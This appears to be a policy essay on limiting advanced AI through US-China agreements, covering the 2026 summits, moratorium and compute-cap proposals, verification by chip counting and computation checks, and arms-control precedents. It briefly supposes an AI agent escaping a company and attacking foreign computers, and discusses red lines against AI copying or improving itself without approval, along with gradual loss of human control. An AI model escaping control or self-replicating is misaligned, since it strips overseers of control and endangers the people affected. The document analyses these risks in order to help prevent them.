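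Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a whole society could lose control of AI even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, the state can collect its revenue from AI companies and has less reason to listen to citizens. Each step might look sensible, since an agency that kept humans making its decisions would be slower and more expensive than one that used AI. People who had lost their economic value would then have less political influence to reverse the trend. Governments funded by oil are a rough precedent, since they are often unresponsive to their citizens.

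Critics of this argument ask why people with well-aligned AI would let it happen. Citizens could ask their own AI systems to explain new laws, warn them about bad ones and bargain on their behalf. Before losing their influence, voters could tax the companies and share the money. Wealthy pensioners already keep their property and votes without working.

This is a good reply if ordinary people have capable AI that is loyal to them and elections still decide who governs. It is weaker where one state keeps the best systems to itself, because officials would have far better advice than the citizens trying to hold them to account. Pensioners are also safe partly because the police and judges who protect their rights are people, some of whom expect to be pensioners one day.

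A government that kept people in charge of important decisions might fall behind a rival that let AI make them, so even officials who saw the danger might do the same. They could at least keep their agencies able to work without AI. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, but brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the navy's satellite navigation.

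## Could the rivals agree to slow down and check each other?

If no state can keep advanced AI to itself for decades, a lasting limit on it would need the consent of every country able to build it. The United States and China would have to agree first, because they have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute and nearly all the leading developers. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but so far they have agreed only to talk about the technology.

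### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their May meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they formally named the talks and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, is almost identical but has "AI" wherever the American version has "SI". The difference matters because a treaty on superintelligence would need a word for it, and Washington now uses that word for AI in general, including chatbots.

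Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Even a vague channel could be useful if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, because Washington could explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But this would require Beijing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

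The leaders went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least in the American account. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would extend the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

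China's record is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

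The two governments have announced a series of talks, a communication channel and some shared opinions. None of these is legally binding, and there are no inspections or penalties. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.

Trump has also rejected more ambitious cooperation. Within a week of the September summit, he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He had already played down the need to slow AI development, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might stifle it, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

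Beijing sounds keener on common rules. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and would keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service. But the country that is behind gives up little by calling for rules, and Xi's public appeals haven't included a limit on what Chinese companies may train. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, and that this makes strong joint action very difficult.

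### What could they limit?

The most ambitious proposal is a moratorium on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Inspectors can't look for a system that doesn't exist yet, so a ban needs a measurable limit. MIRI proposed one in a draft treaty the following month. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and make owners register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. It would also restrict research into more efficient training.

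A cap on new data centres would be much simpler. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of capacity each may add. It argues that AI can't improve itself rapidly without huge amounts of new capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. Companies might welcome a cap, since they are spending enormous sums on data centres while most customers have yet to make full use of current models.

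A rough calculation shows how long a cap might delay progress. Suppose, as before, that leading systems normally become nine times more powerful each year, and that better methods account for a factor of three. If nobody could add electrical power but new chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, systems would still become 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times more powerful annually. A normal year's progress would then take about 18 months. The delay would be longer if companies replaced their chips slowly or found fewer improvements with less compute for experiments, and shorter if they moved chips from serving customers to research.

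Shared red lines would prohibit particular capabilities or uses. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several, including a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Governments might find such rules easier to accept because they leave most of the industry alone. But a company could obey the self-improvement rule by having staff approve every step while AI did nearly all its research, so the rule might not slow an intelligence explosion.

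In a joint project, states would build the most advanced AI together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that only one international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), be allowed to build it, with a moratorium everywhere else. This would end the race among its members, but it would also create a monopoly, and members would have to agree on who ran it.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who could break it, and how |
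|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on superintelligence | Training above a set size, and perhaps some research | A state with hidden chips, a country that never joined, or researchers who find a cheaper method |
| Cap on new capacity | The growth of data centres | Companies could stay within it but install better chips or shift existing ones to research. A state could hide a new site. |
| Red lines | Particular capabilities and uses | Any developer of a capable model, perhaps by accident |
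| Joint project | Who may build the most advanced AI | A member that copied the work for a secret project of its own, or the people running the joint one |

A cap that let each country add the same amount of compute would shrink the American lead in relative terms. If the United States has 72 units and China has 10, and each adds 10, the American advantage falls from about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1. China might like that, although it would have to make or buy enough chips. Washington would probably want a cap proportional to what each side already has, which would preserve its lead.

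### How could inspectors check?

Even if both governments would rather pause together than race, each needs some assurance that the other is pausing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford considered what a state could prove to rivals who assume it may cheat and tamper with its own chips. They concluded that states could eventually verify a wide range of agreements, though small projects and computations involving sensitive information would be hard to check.

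If the two countries agreed not to train any model above a certain size, inspectors would begin by counting chips. Only a few factories make the best ones, so manufacturers could report the serial number and buyer of every new chip, and owners could register where they keep it. Inspectors would then visit a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the country owned a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But the sample would include only registered chips. Manufacturers have already sold millions of chips, smugglers have moved some of them, and China would have to let inspectors into Huawei's supply chain.

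Inspectors would also look for undeclared data centres. Satellites can spot large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity records can show unusual demand. This works well for the biggest sites but is imprecise. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, for example, was about four times its lowest. A small site would be much harder to find. A thousand H100 chips and their cooling need about 1.4 megawatts, roughly what a hospital might use. In a year, those chips could do more than half the computing that went into GPT-4. A state could also hide a larger site inside an aluminium smelter, which may use hundreds of megawatts anyway.

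At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the machines, put seals and cameras on them, and meter their electricity. The meter would show when the chips were working hard but not what they were doing. To learn that, inspectors would need a way to check the computations themselves. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in 2023:

1. During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the weights changes.
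2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights at each stage.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that they match the record.
4. They pick a few stages at random, repeat the training from one to the next, and check that they get the same weights.
5. They add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. A large gap means that the chips were idle or doing something undeclared.

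Developers wouldn't hand their weights and code to a rival's inspectors. They could instead repeat the work inside a sealed facility that both sides had helped to build. Inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined attack by a major state. Inspectors must also be able to distinguish cheating from the slight differences that can appear when the same training is repeated on different chips.

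The last source of information is people. A secret project needs researchers, technicians and builders, any of whom might talk. An agreement could let inspectors interview staff in private, forbid retaliation, and offer rewards or asylum. In July, more than 1,100 AI employees asked for an international slowdown, which suggests that American projects would have plenty of willing witnesses. Chinese employees would risk far more. Whistleblowing would therefore probably expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, so Washington would want other safeguards as well.

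| Method | How ready it is | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Ready for large sites | Small sites, and chips hidden inside other industries |
| Counting chips | Could start soon for new chips, but past sales need an audit | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Visits to data centres | Ready once governments allow access | Military sites that a state keeps closed |
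| Checking computations | Needs years of development and testing | Small training runs, and research that looks like ordinary use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start now with legal protection | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

In a 2025 RAND paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommended combining several independent methods so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. If three methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a cheat would escape all three one time in eight. That is true only if the methods are independent, and hiding a data centre in a military base could defeat satellites, inspectors and chip registers at once.

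Even a good inspection system would miss two kinds of progress. A researcher can work out a more efficient algorithm with a whiteboard and a few chips, so an inspector might see nothing until somebody used it. When AI does AI research, most of the computing is running existing models, which looks much like serving customers, so an agreement that limited only large training runs could miss the start of an intelligence explosion. To detect it, inspectors would have to know what companies were using their AI agents for, which is the information developers most want to keep from competitors.

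### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar difficulties in 1946. That March, a committee advising the State Department proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee thought inspections alone would fail if states kept their own plants for peaceful purposes. If only the authority could legally own such plants, finding a national one would prove that a state was cheating. MAGIC applies much the same logic to AI.

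Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. The authority and its inspectors would start work first, and the United States would give up its bombs later, in stages. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Gromyko refused to give up the veto.

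Each position made sense for the side that held it. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans still had the bomb, while Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before they could check anything. A UN commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. Soviet physicists had started their first nuclear reactor a few days before the vote. Stalin was probably determined to have a bomb whatever the plan said, so a better sequence might not have saved it.

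An AI agreement could get stuck on the same question of who moves first. Washington would want to inspect Chinese data centres before it slowed down, while Beijing might want the United States to give up some of its lead first. Chinese officials would also worry that the United States could use a list of their data centres to pick targets, particularly if it was preparing to sabotage AI projects. The two sides could move in small matched steps. Each might let inspectors into one data centre, then stop building another, then let inspectors into a third, so that neither had to trust the other with much at any step.

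The United States and China can both veto action by the Security Council, so an agreement centred on the UN, as China prefers, would need some other way to respond to cheating. The simplest is to let each side resume its own work if the other breaks the rules. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took another approach. UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them off, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back.

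### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of an agreement without verification. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it had set up a large new weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned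 the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials apparently assumed it was lying, and the Americans had no good way to prove otherwise. A ban without verification can therefore fail because one side cheats or because an honest side cannot prove that it is complying.

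Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. They had a point, since a vaccine laboratory can look very much like a weapons laboratory. AI has the same problem, because the same data centre can serve a hospital and train a weapon. But a large AI project is at least easier to find than a biological laboratory, because of the chips and electricity it needs. Pasechnik's defection is also the best historical argument for protecting whistleblowers, though it came some fifteen years after the programme began.

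### Why inspections worked for missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had far better verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692, and each side's inspectors had watched the other do it.

Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors checked the lists. At first, each could also make up to 20 visits a year at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and its container was large enough to hold a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate to see inside. Inspections continued until 2001, as the treaty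 provided.

Several features made this possible. A missile is a large object with no civilian use. The treaty banned the whole class, so finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation. A limit of 500 would have forced inspectors to count every missile in the country. Replacing a destroyed missile also takes time and a factory, whereas nobody can prove that no copy of a deleted AI model's weights remains.

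An AI agreement could have some of these advantages if it limited chips and buildings, which are at least physical. Inspectors could live beside chip factories, as inspectors once lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk. But almost every chip has a lawful use, so inspectors would have to monitor how owners used millions of chips. Good verification also depends on governments wanting the treaty to work. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, partly because he wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West.

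In 2014, thirteen years after inspections under the INF Treaty stopped, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty had lasted three decades between two countries, but it was vulnerable once a third country could build the missiles they had given up.

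### How long could an agreement last?

AI would put an agreement under pressure much sooner, because training a model to a given capability takes less and less compute. Under MIRI's proposed limits, a group of chips small enough to avoid registration might not stay harmless for long. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take only about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years, and the same 16 chips could do that training in a week.

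The parties could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary offices and universities. Or they could restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, as MIRI recommends. Governments would then have to decide which scientific ideas people may study or publish, and such rules would be very hard to enforce and easy to abuse. Training efficiency might improve more slowly during a moratorium anyway, because many improvements come from large experiments that the agreement would prevent. Even so, an agreement that relies on limiting chips is more likely to last for years than for decades.

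More countries would also become able to break the agreement. Suppose each member has a 2% chance every year of leaving or cheating. With two members, there is a 67% chance that both are still complying after ten years. With ten members, the chance falls to 13%. One defection needn't destroy the agreement, however. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but no other member has left. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the damage would be much more serious, since either could probably build the banned system faster than the others could respond.

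### What would keep members in?

Requiring notice before withdrawal can make a treaty safer to join. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. Notice is useful if it gives the other members time to react before the departing state has the weapon. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to provide time to react to cheating as well, by ensuring that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, compared with two or three months before.

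For AI, that margin could be short. A state with a million H100s serving customers could switch them to training and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, in a month. The parties could lengthen the margin by spreading chips among many sites, limiting the speed of the connections between them, or keeping some under joint seal. But the United States has far more chips than China and would start with a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. China would therefore have good reason to ask for limits on existing American compute as well as on new data centres.

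Members also need benefits that they would lose by cheating. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes letting countries that are further behind build more data centres to serve their own people. Leading states could also promise members cheap access to good models, medical discoveries and help with cyber defence, and withdraw these from any country that cheated. That promise would have to be harder to break than ordinary commercial agreements, because Washington cut off commercial access for every foreigner with a single letter in June 2026.

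Sharing benefits can also spread the dangerous technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, using heavy water from the United States. Sharing access to a model over the internet is safer than sharing chips or weights, because the provider can watch for misuse and stop it. But the provider can also cut off access, which makes the receiving country dependent on it. An international body could reduce this dependence by running the models itself and having its members decide jointly who loses access.

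The United States and China could test the easier parts of verification without agreeing to a moratorium. Each could let the other's inspectors count the chips at one commercial data centre, and their engineers could try to fool a prototype system for checking computations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who on each side will take the other's call when one happens.
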